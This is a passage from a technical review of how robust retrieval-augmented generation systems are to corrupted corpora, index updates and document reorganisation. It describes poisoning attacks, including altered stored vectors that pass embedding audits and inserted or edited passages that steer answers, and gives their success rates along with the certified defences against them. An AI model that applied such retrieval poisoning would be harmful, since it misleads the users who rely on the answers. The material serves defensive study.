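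| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

The first row is the difference they measured between two types of processor running the same model at full precision. The last row is a tolerance wide enough to accept nearly all honest results when one side runs MiniLM in a faster 8-bit form. The 0.95 row uses the same threshold as the detector that missed Patil's edited numbers. An audit of stored vectors at that threshold would leave almost every question open.

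These percentages cover only questions for which the right chunk originally ranked first, which were 78% of the answerable ones with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. Over all answerable questions, the figures for 0.999 are about 19% and 12%. The percentages also assume that the attacker knows the question's exact wording. When the attacker knew only other questions about the same passage, the rates at 0.999 fell to 4.5% and 2.3%. Each question counts separately, so the law doesn't show that a single altered index could mislead a quarter of users at once.

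A wrong first result does not always harm the answer, because at the smallest tolerances the runner-up is often a near-copy of the right chunk. In a test on a Raspberry Pi, the attack was to bring one fixed, unrelated note into the model's prompt, which is harder than promoting a runner-up. With a tolerance of 0.999, the note got in for 2% of questions, and 74% of answers were correct, against 75% without an attack. With the 8-bit tolerance, it got in for 94% of questions, and correct answers fell to 39%.

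Most large indexes make the problem worse because they compress embeddings to save memory. A compressed vector differs from the original even when everyone is honest, so an audit that compares the two has to allow for the difference. The table gives the ranges over five collections and both models, with the tolerance set just wide enough to avoid false alarms.

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions open to manipulation |
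|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit levels | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit levels | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation (each short stretch of the vector replaced by the nearest entry in a codebook) | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Signs only | 41–47° | 100% |

The paper also reports an attack on a product-quantisation index of 57,638 documents, built with the search library FAISS. The attack altered the stored entry of one document for each of 60 target questions. All 60 altered entries passed the audit, and the chosen document came first for 25% of the questions (95% confidence interval 16–37%). This is well below the 100% in the table, which measures how loose the audit is, not how often an attack will work. A 25% success rate is still enough to rule out the audit as a safeguard.

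Their remedy is to compare the compressed codes instead of the vectors. The auditor embeds the text again, compresses the result with the same codebook and checks that each code matches the stored one. Honest codes can differ where a value falls very near the boundary between two levels, so the auditor also accepts the neighbouring code if its own calculated value is that close. It then overwrites the stored codes with its own, so whoever wrote the originals no longer has any influence on the search. Requiring an exact match would have rejected about 9% of honest BGE-M3 vectors in the 8-bit format. With a narrow allowance at the boundaries, the check accepted every honest vector in the samples from three hardware platforms.

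Overwriting alone would also repair the index, but checking first leaves a record that something was wrong, which gives the operator a reason to examine the ingestion program. The procedure takes as long as embedding the corpus again, which was 277 seconds for the 57,638 documents with MiniLM on a laptop's processor. The guarantee depends on a trusted copy of the codebook and the model settings, and it doesn't cover the links that many indexes keep between neighbouring vectors to speed up searches. A device that embeds all the text itself and discards the supplied vectors doesn't need the codebook check.

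Margins are also useful for honest changes. Suppose an operator switches to a faster version of the embedding program, and this moves every chunk's embedding by at most β while the questions' embeddings stay the same. The right chunk may end up β further away and the runner-up β closer, so any question with a margin above 2β keeps its first result. The median margin for BGE-M3 on SQuAD was 5.2°, so if a change moved the chunks by no more than 2.6°, the first result would be certain to stay the same for about half of those questions, and the operator could test the others. There is no such limit when a document is split differently, because the new chunks contain different text and their embeddings can be any distance from the old ones.

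### Answering from each passage separately

While all these checks concern the corpus, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, RobustRAG, that changes only what happens after the search. An ordinary system puts all retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single malicious passage can control the answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a malicious passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

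The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where the most common answer wins. Suppose the search returns ten passages, and an attacker can insert one. The inserted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked of the ten and leaves the other nine. If six of those nine lead to answer A, two to answer B and one to no answer, A is four votes ahead. The attacker can add one vote to B, making it six to three, and A still wins. In general, if k′ is the number of inserted passages, the result is certain whenever

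votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

with the votes counted over the passages that remain. The content of the inserted passages doesn't matter, nor does how much the attacker knows about the system. That is what "certified" means here: the result holds for every possible attack of that size, including ones that nobody has invented.

Free-text answers are harder to count as votes, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One method extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops those below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. To certify a question, a program works out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold or keep below it, generates an answer for every possible combination and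 takes the worst answer. The other method adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token across the separate passages. Each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so a few passages can't overturn a large lead.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and ten Google results per question. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the Mistral-7B model answered 71% correctly with the keyword method, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that no single inserted passage would make the answer wrong. Accuracy was 72% under the attacks they ran, but the model might not answer the additional 34% correctly under a better attack. Answers took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as in an ordinary system.

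Edits are harder to withstand than insertions. An inserted passage displaces the lowest-ranked one, while someone who edits can choose a passage that supports the right answer, taking a vote from the winner and giving it to the rival. When Xiang and colleagues allowed one edited passage, the certified share dropped from 71% to 59% for multiple-choice questions and from 38% to 28% for RealtimeQA with keywords. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the token method's certified share fell from 29% to 13%. The first figure in each pair is for insertion and is the better known.

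There is a good argument for using RobustRAG instead of tracking changes. A change log helps only if its reader judges the changes well, while RobustRAG needs no one to judge a change or its cause. A clerk's typing error, a malicious edit and a bug in the PDF reader each count as one bad passage, so the same inequality covers all three. RobustRAG also works when the bad passage was there before record-keeping began, and for web pages, whose owners don't share their edit histories. Where several independent sources state each fact, it could make much of the reviewing unnecessary.

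A company's corpus seldom repeats a fact across many pages, because the people who maintain it try not to write the same thing twice. The remote-work rule, for example, appears on one page of the staff handbook. Suppose someone changes "three days" to "two days" on that page. The search returns ten passages, nine of which have nothing to do with the question. The model answers "I don't know" nine times and "two days" once. RobustRAG doesn't count the "I don't know" answers, so the false answer wins by one vote to none. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the useful passages have to outnumber the malicious ones, and that otherwise even a human reader couldn't work out the answer. Patil's comparison of figures across sources also needs a majority. When there is only one source, a record of the page's earlier text reveals the edit.

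Copies don't necessarily make a majority vote more reliable. If an import program copied a figure from one place onto five pages, a mistake at the source produces five wrong votes. If the company then corrects only one of those pages, the other four outvote it. A guarantee that no single edited passage can change an answer also applies to correct edits, so the answers best protected from tampering are also the slowest to reflect a new policy.

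Answering from each passage separately also causes trouble with the reorganised handbook, where the rule is now in one document and the exception for contractors in another. Asked whether a contractor may work remotely, the model would answer yes from the first and no from the second. If a welcome letter and a list of benefits repeat the rule, yes wins by three to one, although all four passages are accurate. The correct answer requires reading the rule and the exception together, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine several passages to future work. RobustRAG can put neighbouring results into small groups, which helps if the two passages rank side by side. But with fewer groups, each bad passage affects a larger share of the votes.

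An operator also can't attach the certificate to a live answer, because the certification program starts from passages known to be clean and needs the correct answer for comparison. It measures in advance how a system would cope with a given set of questions.

### Newer certificates

Later methods aim to keep more of the information that is lost when the model answers from each document separately. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) still gets a separate answer from each document, but uses these answers only to find out which documents disagree. A second model compares the answers in pairs and marks contradictions. The system then picks the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives the whole set to the language model. If the second model makes no mistakes and fewer than half the documents are malicious,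 the set consists of exactly the good ones.

Real checkers make mistakes, and the theorem that allows for them has demanding conditions. At most a fifth of the documents may be malicious, and the checker's rate of false contradictions between good documents must be below μ/m, where m is the number of good documents and μ is a constant smaller than one half. That rate must therefore be below 6.25% for ten documents with two malicious, and below about 3.1% for twenty with four malicious. The theorem gives near-certainty only when the number of documents is large, but the checker must become more accurate as that number grows. The model that Shen and colleagues used gets about 91% of a standard test right. That test also counts other kinds of error, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the model meets the condition comfortably.

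The preference for high-ranked documents makes sense for web search, where reaching the top results takes effort, but it does not protect against an insider who edits a page that already ranks first. If that page is the only one on its subject, no other document contradicts it, and the system keeps it.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for outliers instead. They measure how each retrieved document shifts the internal state of a separate model that has just read the question, find the centre of those shifts and discard the documents furthest from it. They prove that this removes every malicious document if malicious documents are in the minority, the good ones cluster together, and every malicious one lies at least a certain distance from every good one. The proof depends mostly on the last condition, which they acknowledge a false document needn't satisfy.

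In the main tests, with one malicious document among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time. The filter lowered accuracy in some settings. With no attack, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% on questions from MS MARCO, a set of search queries, compared with 86% for an undefended system. All the attacks inserted new documents, so the tests don't show whether changing one number in an existing page would shift the internal state enough for the filter to detect it. The filter could also discard a correct page that is the only source for a fact, because that page may look like an outlier among nine irrelevant ones.

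*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes defences for the search step and tabulates where its sufficient condition for robustness holds. In one table, the condition fails for all 91 combinations of settings. The defence may still work in those cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, prove a limit on movement. Their method forms every possible combination of n passages from the K retrieved, represents each combination as a point, and picks the one at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. If ε passages are malicious, the combinations without any of them must still be a majority:

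C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. If ten passages are taken in pairs, two malicious ones leave 28 clean pairs out of 45, which is enough, but three leave only 21. If the passages are taken in threes, the method can tolerate only one malicious passage. Under this condition, Tan and colleagues show that malicious passages can move the chosen point by at most twice the radius of a ball that still contains a majority of the points whichever ε passages change. They first state that clean and malicious passages needn't be separated, but later assume that they are in order to relate the centre to the clean ones.

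In one test with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the method kept 71% of answers correct and let 1% of attacks succeed. The theorem concerns the position of an embedding, and Patil's measurements show that this position can barely change when a number does. Changing the deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 may move a passage's embedding by only about three degrees, so a system can stay well within the proven limit and still give taxpayers the wrong figure.

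## Experiments on ordinary updates and reorganised documents

No theorem limits how much answers can change when someone splits a document or adds a thousand new ones, so researchers have to measure the effect. Comparing one answer from before an update with one from after it exaggerates the effect, because a language model sometimes answers the same question differently even when the corpus has not changed.

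### Measuring excess answer churn

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li describe a method they call the Snapshot Compatibility Audit, in which the tester asks every question twice at each snapshot. Let A₁ and A₂ be the answers from the old snapshot and B₁ and B₂ the answers from the new one. Let s(x, y) be 1 if two answers mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. Then, for each question:

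within = ½ · [s(A₁, A₂) + s(B₁, B₂)]

across = ¼ · [s(A₁, B₁) + s(A₁, B₂) + s(A₂, B₁) + s(A₂, B₂)]

Excess answer churn is the average of (within − across) over all questions. If the system answers "three days" both times before an update and "two days" both times after it, within is 1 and across is 0, so the question scores 1, the maximum. If the system is equally likely to give either answer at both snapshots, within and across both average ½, so the question scores 0 on average. Comparing just one answer from before the update with one from after would show a change for that question half the time.

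Ning and Li applied this to FineWeb, a large collection of web pages that a search service had already divided into seven shards. The old snapshot contained one shard and the new one contained all seven. The prompt, the DeepSeek model and the number of retrieved documents (eight) stayed the same. They ran 400 questions from Natural Questions on both snapshots. A model then judged which answers meant the same thing, and it was not shown which snapshot they came from.

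Answers from different snapshots disagreed 21.125% of the time, and repeated answers from the same snapshot disagreed 10.875% of the time. Excess answer churn is the difference:

21.125% − 10.875% = 10.250 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.2 to 13.4 points. About half of the raw disagreement came from the model's own variation. The correction was much larger when Ning and Li compared wording instead of meaning. Wording differed in 81.2% of pairs across snapshots and 74.8% of repeats, which leaves a difference of 6.4 points.

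Excess churn isn't the share of questions whose answer changed, because it gives little weight to small shifts. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, the expected contribution of one question is

½ · Σ [p_old(y) − p_new(y)]²

If the chance of "three days" falls from 90% to 70% and the chance of "two days" rises by the same amount, the sum gives ½ · (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04. One user in five now gets a different answer, but the question adds only 4% of the maximum. The score can therefore be low even when the answers to many questions have shifted modestly.

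The shifts in this study were mostly complete. Ning and Li counted 40 stable flips, which are questions where the two old answers agreed with each other, the two new answers agreed with each other, and neither old answer matched either new one. These flips account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system named the *Devastator* both times with one shard and the *Executor* both times with seven.

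The retrieved documents changed far more than the answers. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents retrieved for a question were the same at both snapshots, and for 28% of the questions none were. Yet 79% of the answer pairs across snapshots agreed. An alarm triggered by any change in the retrieved documents would have gone off for all 400 questions.

### How accuracy hid the changes

Exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word after minor clean-up, fell by only 1.5 points, from 16.6% to 15.1%. Across 800 before-and-after pairs, 46 answers stopped matching the reference and 34 began to, so gains offset most of the losses and the net loss was 12 answers, or 1.5%. In another 155 pairs, one non-matching answer replaced another, which doesn't affect the score. These counts include some of the model's ordinary variation, but they show that a small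 change in accuracy can hide many changed answers.

The low scores are partly due to strict marking, because a long answer that contains the right name can fail an exact match. For 35 of the 40 stable flips, none of the four answers matched the reference. Some of those flips were harmless. One question asked for the top three in the Grand National without naming a year, and the system switched from the 2013 race to the 2019 one. Other flips were improvements. With one shard the system couldn't identify who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, but with seven it correctly named Polly Walker. An operator can use churn to detect that answers changed, but someone still has to read them to find out whether they got worse.

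| Test | Questions | Excess answer churn (points) | Stable flips | Change in exact-match accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 400 | 10.25 | 40 | −1.50 |
| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 200 | 2.13 | 5 | +1.25 |
| Natural Questions, second DeepSeek model | 100 | 8.75 | 6 | +3.00 |

The effect was much smaller on TriviaQA, where the model gave the same answer to nearly every repeated question. The second DeepSeek model ran through a different interface, so its result supports the finding but doesn't separate the model's influence from that of the set-up. On the same 100 questions, the original model's churn was 9.25 points. In a check on 50 questions, an OpenAI judge agreed with the original judge on 96% of pairs, but no person reviewed the judgments.

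Comparing only the first and last snapshots can also miss changes. Ning and Li ran an intermediate snapshot with three shards and found six questions on which the answer flipped and then flipped back. Users in the middle period would have received a different answer from the one given at the first and last snapshots.

The study added documents but did not reorganise any. It also added the shards in one fixed order, so the result can't separate the effect of having more documents from the effect of having those particular ones. The model scored slightly higher with no documents (17.6%) than with seven shards, which means it could often answer from what it learned in training, but it could not do this for questions about a company's private handbook.

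### How the handbook loses its exception

The staff handbook shows how answers could change without any new information. Before the split, the three-day rule and the exception for contractors are in one chunk on a page headed "Remote work". An employee or a contractor asks, "How many days a week can I work from home?" and the system retrieves the top five chunks. That chunk ranks first, and the model's answer includes both the rule and the exception.

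Then the company splits the handbook, and the following happens:

1. The rule goes into a document called "Working arrangements". The exception goes into one called "Contractors", under the heading "Site access".
2. The exception has lost the heading "Remote work", which was the only sign near it that it concerned working from home. The words "contractors must work on site" mention neither home nor remote work.
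3. The chunking program puts the exception in the same chunk as two paragraphs on badges and parking. The chunk's embedding now mostly reflects badges and parking.
4. The search ranks the chunks against the question. With invented but plausible scores, the result might look like this:

| Rank | Chunk | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working arrangements: the remote-work rule | 0.81 |
| 2 | Benefits: a list that includes remote days | 0.66 |
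| 3 | Welcome letter: a paragraph on flexible working | 0.63 |
| 4 | Equipment: desks and screens for home use | 0.60 |
| 5 | Expenses: travel between home and office | 0.52 |
| 6 | Contractors: site access, with the exception | 0.47 |

5. The model receives the first five chunks and answers, "Up to three days a week."

That answer is right for employees and wrong for contractors, although nobody changed a sentence. The text the model received is consistent, so it gives the model no reason to express uncertainty. A tester whose reference answer is "three days" would mark the new answer correct, as before.

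The failure depends on how people phrase the question. "Can contractors work from home?" would probably bring the contractors chunk into the top five, because the question mentions contractors. But most people would ask "How many days can I work from home?", and a contractor who asks that gets the wrong answer.

### Experiments on headings and chunk boundaries

The example is possible, but it requires several unlucky steps in a row. Experiments give some idea of how often each step matters. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tested the effect of a lost heading. They put each chunk's heading path, such as "Handbook > Remote work", in front of its text before embedding it. As a placebo, they used real heading paths from other documents, so the added text looked the same but was unrelated to the chunk. They scored the search from 0 to 1, with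 higher scores when the evidence appeared earlier in the results.

Correct headings scored 0.010 higher than the placebo on 951 questions about Wikipedia articles and 0.016 higher on 4,303 questions about research papers. Splitting the text at section boundaries instead of at fixed lengths improved scores two to four times as much as adding the headings. All these effects are small, so moving a passage under an unrelated heading will usually change its rank very little. But a small change still matters for a chunk in fifth place, and an average over thousands of questions is a poor guide to the effect on a single sentence that depended on its heading for its meaning.

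Other experiments changed the chunk boundaries. In *Adaptive Chunking*, de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026) split 33 legal, technical and social-science PDFs in different ways and kept the search, model and prompt the same. Their method chooses how to split each document using measures such as how many tables and paragraphs stay whole. GPT-4.1 judged whether the ten retrieved chunks contained everything needed for the reference answer.

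| Chunking method | Retrieval completeness | Questions answered (of 99) | Correctness of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for each document | 67.7% | 65 | 78.0% |
| One chunk per page | 59.1% | 49 | 73.3% |
| LangChain's standard splitter | 58.1% | 49 | 70.1% |

Splitting the same documents differently therefore changed retrieval by 8 to 10 points. Multiplying the last two columns gives about 51 correct answers for the adaptive method, against 36 and 34 for the others. The test was small, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions and the answers. Users could also see most of the damage from poor chunking, because the model replied that it didn't know. In the handbook example, by contrast, the model is given a rule that looks complete, and it answers.

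Kim and colleagues came closest to testing a reorganisation. They took questions that the system reliably answered correctly with its documents and incorrectly without them. Then they halved every chunk, merged neighbouring chunks in pairs, or moved all the boundaries by half a chunk, without changing the wording, and checked whether the answers stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the system broke the expected relation between old and new answers, almost always by changing an answer that should have stayed the same. The last column shows the effect of random typing errors in 1% of characters instead.

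| Dataset | Halved chunks | Moved boundaries | Merged chunks | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAonBD (financial) | 14.7 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| ConvFinQA (financial) | 9.3 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| FinQA (financial) | 7.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| TAT-DQA (financial) | 5.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| RepLiQA (invented people and places) | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

In one RepLiQA case, the system had correctly answered that a runner named Emily faced "a minor ankle sprain" during marathon training. After the boundaries moved, it retrieved another part of the same story and answered that the obstacle was fitting training around a full-time job. Both answers come from the document, and a reader without it would find either believable.

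Kim and colleagues didn't subtract the disagreement between repeated answers, so these percentages aren't excess churn. The typing errors serve as a rough baseline instead. On the four financial datasets, moving the boundaries broke 4 to 9 percentage points more answers than typing errors did, but on RepLiQA it broke no more than they did. The boundaries probably matter most in financial reports, where a cut can separate a table from the line needed to interpret its figures.

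The system also retrieved only one chunk per question by default, so the right chunk had to rank first. Retrieving five chunks fixed about a third of the failures caused by changes to the index, but only 4% of those on RepLiQA. A company that retrieves five or ten chunks should therefore see fewer failures of this kind than the table suggests. Reranking fixed half of the failures caused by halving the chunks.

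A pipeline that discards very short chunks can lose the answers they contain. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cutting the text into 80-token chunks and discarding the shortest pieces made 23 of 500 questions unanswerable before any search. With 140-token chunks, the number was 3. If the company put the exception for contractors on its own page as a single short sentence, such a pipeline would drop the page from the index.

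Two common remedies have limits. One is to overlap neighbouring chunks so that a cut is less likely to separate related sentences. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that a 20% overlap made the index 25% larger and produced no measurable gain on Natural Questions. Overlap also can't help in the handbook example, because the rule and the exception are now in separate documents.

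The other remedy is to retrieve more chunks, which would bring the sixth-ranked exception into the prompt. Bennani and Moslonka's 8-billion-parameter model abstained on about 30% of questions when it received 500 tokens of text and on about 11% when it received 10,000, but its answers got worse beyond roughly 2,500 tokens. The *Systems-Level Analysis* reported a similar result with a smaller, older model. Going from three chunks to five found the right source more often but lowered the answer score from 0.54 to 0.43. Larger current models can handle much longer prompts, so those limits don't apply to them, but an operator who raises k should check the answers as well as the search results.

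### Why wording can matter so little

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the chunking experiments. They compared the original text of retrieved Wikipedia pages with thirteen versions that were shortened, summarised, paraphrased or broken up. They used a judge model to measure answer retention, which is whether a page known to contain the answer still contained it after each transformation. The table gives a selection of results for Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the four models they tested, on 2,391 questions.

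| Version of the pages | Length compared with the original | Answer retention | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Paraphrased by Llama | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| Turned into lists of facts by Gemma | 119% | 98.8% | 81.1% |
| Short summary written for the question by Llama | 2% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| Half of the words removed, leaving broken sentences | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
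| Least informative sentences removed | 51% | 81.9% | 69.8% |
| Short extract chosen by keyword search | 4% | 52.8% | 60.7% |

Qwen's accuracy dropped sharply only when the transformation removed the answer. New wording, bullet points and even broken grammar had little effect if the answer was still there. Two other models gave similar results. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo, performed poorly on long inputs and did better with summaries than with the original pages.

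Both findings can hold because they concern different stages. Ross and colleagues made sure that every question came with a page containing the answer. The search had missed it for 39% of the questions, and for those they put it in by hand. They therefore measured how well a model reads evidence that it has received. The chunking experiments let the search succeed or fail, so they also measured whether the evidence arrived. In a simple form:

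accuracy = f · a + (1 − f) · b

Here f is the share of questions for which the search finds the evidence, a is the model's accuracy with that evidence, and b is its accuracy without it. Ross and colleagues held f at 1 and found that changes in wording barely affect a. Re-chunking, which means cutting the text in a new way, mainly changes f. Qwen's accuracy was 81% with the evidence (a) and 40% when it received no documents (b). If re-chunking lowered f by nine points, accuracy would fall by roughly 0.09 × (81 − 40), or about 4 points. With a private handbook, b would be close to zero and the loss would be about 7 points.

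Ross and colleagues also chose questions with short factual answers that a single page could supply. The reorganised handbook would pass a test of this kind because "three days" is still there and easy to find, but a complete answer needed the second passage, which went missing. Retention is a useful check after a reorganisation only if the reference answer includes the exceptions.

The same experiment is the best available evidence on documents rewritten by an AI model. Qwen answered equally well from paraphrases, and no model consistently preferred text written by its own family. A paraphrase can still distort a document's meaning in ways that a test of short facts wouldn't detect, for example by changing "contractors must work on site" to "contractors normally work on site".

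Rewriting can also change which passages the search finds. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which embedding-based searches ranked AI-written passages above human ones with similar content. This bias depends on how the search model was trained. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), training on MS MARCO consistently produced it, while training on a version of Natural Questions shifted the model's rankings towards human text. If a company had an AI model tidy half of its handbook, the tidied pages could rank above the untouched ones for reasons unrelated to their content.

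*On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) proposes using this effect deliberately, by having a model modify documents and write new ones so that searches find them more easily. It also introduces measures of whether the new text is faithful to the old. These measures would be useful for reviewing any AI rewrite.

### When old and new copies compete

A reorganisation often leaves old copies behind, in an archive folder or as orphaned chunks in the index. These can keep the handbook answers complete for a while, but they cause problems when the content next changes. If the company cuts the allowance from three days to two and edits only the new document, the index will hold a chunk with each figure, and similarity scores will be almost no help in identifying the current one.

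*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60. A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions. Patil's measurements of edited numbers are consistent with this.

In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for studying outdated information, two embedding models retrieved outdated passages for more than half of the questions. Reranking brought up more of the current passages but did not remove the outdated ones. Outdated passages hurt the answers far more than irrelevant ones did, because they directly address the user's question and are therefore harder to ignore.

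Memory systems for AI agents, which store statements from earlier conversations, have the same problem. *StaleBench* (2026) found that one such system kept 857 memories for 329 statements and gave the model both a current and an outdated value 95% of the time. Another system's default search returned facts already marked as invalid alongside valid ones. Simple wrapper programs with no AI model improved the two releases by 18 and 37 points.

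Standard benchmarks probably make these problems look rarer than they are. Company collections contain many more near-duplicates than sets like Natural Questions, according to *RARE* (2026), and results from collections with few near-duplicates can overstate how well a search will work on company documents. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) tries to correct for this with questions about pairs of near-duplicate documents in which the newer one invalidates specific facts in the older. A system that retrieves only the older document will report its outdated facts as current.

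### Questions about versions and changes

Some users need an older version of a document, such as a developer who still runs last year's software or a lawyer who needs the law as it stood in 2019. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a record of versions helps answer these users' questions, using two new datasets. VersionQA-Software has 869 questions about 882 versions of open-source documentation and change logs. VersionQA-Legal has 547 questions about 355 versions of five amended UK Acts.

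One example concerns PyTorch, a machine learning toolkit. One of its components gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1. When someone asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, an ordinary search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because all the later pages describe the setting and that one doesn't. The correct answer is that the setting doesn't exist in 2.0, but the model receives several pages that give a default value for it.

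VersionRAG attaches a document name and version to every chunk. A model reads the question, works out which document and version it concerns, and restricts the search to those chunks. When it builds the index, the system also compares each version with the next and stores a description of every difference as a searchable item. The table gives the range of accuracy across four language models.

| System | Software | Legislation |
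|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 34–58% | 21–26% |
| VersionRAG without stored changes | 79–87% | 65–70% |
| VersionRAG | 84–94% | 68–75% |

An earlier version of the paper included a smaller test in which VersionRAG scored 90% and ordinary RAG scored 58%. Other papers still quote those figures.

Most of the gain comes from the version labels. Stuhlmann and colleagues store the documents in a graph, a network of linked records. With the one model they tested, a plain filter on the labels scored 85.5%, compared with 86.1% for the graph without its stored changes. An operator who already records chunk provenance could add such a filter without new infrastructure.

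Storing changes helps the system answer questions about what changed. For example, Python's documentation mentions a setting called PYTHON_PRESITE in version 3.13 but not in 3.12, and no page says that 3.13 added it. Search can't retrieve that fact because it exists only in the difference between two pages. On questions of this kind, the best-performing model answered 86% correctly with the stored changes and 59% without them. When the system without stored changes failed on a question about software changes, it gave a confident wrong answer about 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

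Gaps in the archive make the answers less precise but not much less reliable. Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions and asked 107 of these questions again. The system identified the exact version in only 20% of cases, down from 82%, but in 85% it correctly identified the two surviving versions between which the change happened. An archive with monthly snapshots could therefore show that the remote-work rule changed in March, but not on which day.

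The datasets contain about equal numbers of six types of question, four of which require the system to track versions. Staff who ask about remote work rarely name a version of the handbook, so the 94% figure isn't a forecast for ordinary use. Keeping old text out of the live index may be enough for them. A model also wrote the questions and reference answers, and a check of 120 answers found two wrong and two partly correct.

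VersionRAG would have trouble with the reorganised handbook. It treats the versions of each document as a single line, each replacing the one before, but a handbook split into several documents has several successors. If the system compared the old page only with "Working arrangements", it would record the exception for contractors as deleted, although the sentence had moved to another file. Stuhlmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested branching histories.

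### Rebuilding the index and the missing experiment

A reorganisation usually ends with rebuilding the index, which can itself change the search results. Large indexes use shortcuts to find near neighbours, and *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) explains that some of these shortcuts involve chance. One common type of index links chunks into a network partly at random, and another sorts them into groups that depend on a random starting point. Two indexes built from identical chunks can therefore return different neighbours. Once built, an index can be quite stable. Ning and Li searched theirs twice for every question and got exactly the same documents both times. An operator can fix the random starting point, or compare the new index with an exact search on a sample of questions before switching over.

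Researchers have studied the choice of index more than repeated builds of the same index. *Towards Robustness* (2025) compared several index types and settings, including in a system that can search again when it finds nothing useful. Two-thirds of those second searches also failed to find relevant documents. The failures were partly hidden when a larger model answered from what it had learned in training, which would not work for questions about a private handbook.

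Changing the embedding model has a larger and less predictable effect. Kim and colleagues replaced OpenAI's small embedding model with its large one, which was supposed to be better. The share of broken answers was 0% on TAT-DQA, 2% on RepLiQA, 4% on FinQA, 13% on VQAonBD and 14% on ConvFinQA. Retrieving five chunks instead of one repaired about half of the failures.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reorganising documents. Kim and colleagues re-split documents in place, so no sentence moved to another document or came under a new heading. Ross and colleagues changed the text but always supplied the right page. Ning and Li suggest that their audit could check a new chunking method, but they tested only the addition of documents.

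In *One Retrieval to Cover Them All*, Ratnakar, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "reorganization" to mean grouping support articles that customers tend to need together, without moving or splitting any text. During a search, they fetch candidates from the same group. One search then covered 58% of the articles a customer needed in a session, up from 41%. They built most of the test sessions from the same groups, which favours their method, and they didn't evaluate the answers.

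A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could take a real handbook, move sentences between documents without changing them, and delete the old pages so that leftover copies couldn't hide a loss. They would ask every question twice before the move and twice after it, then repeat the comparison with an index rebuilt from the unmoved text, to separate the effect of the move from that of the rebuild. For some questions, like the contractor's, the correct answer would have to depend on a sentence that the question doesn't mention.

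## Experiments on checking the content of a change

None of those experiments involved anyone trying to mislead users. An operator worried about tampering would like a program that reads each change and flags the harmful ones. Researchers have built many such programs, but their studies often don't separate spotting a malicious new document from spotting a malicious edit to a document that staff already trust.

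A new document has to rank high before it can do harm, and the text an attacker adds to achieve this can expose it. Editing an existing document is easier for the attacker because the document already ranks high for the questions it answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) covers only this case, with an attacker who can rewrite stored passages but can't change which passages the search returns. But an edited document has a previous version to compare it with. Comparing hashes finds every edit, so the hard part is telling malicious edits from honest ones.

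The studies also use different measures. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's false answer. The detection rate is the share of malicious changes that a program flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest changes that it flags. Most studies report the attack success rate, which can fall for reasons unrelated to detection.

### Detecting added documents

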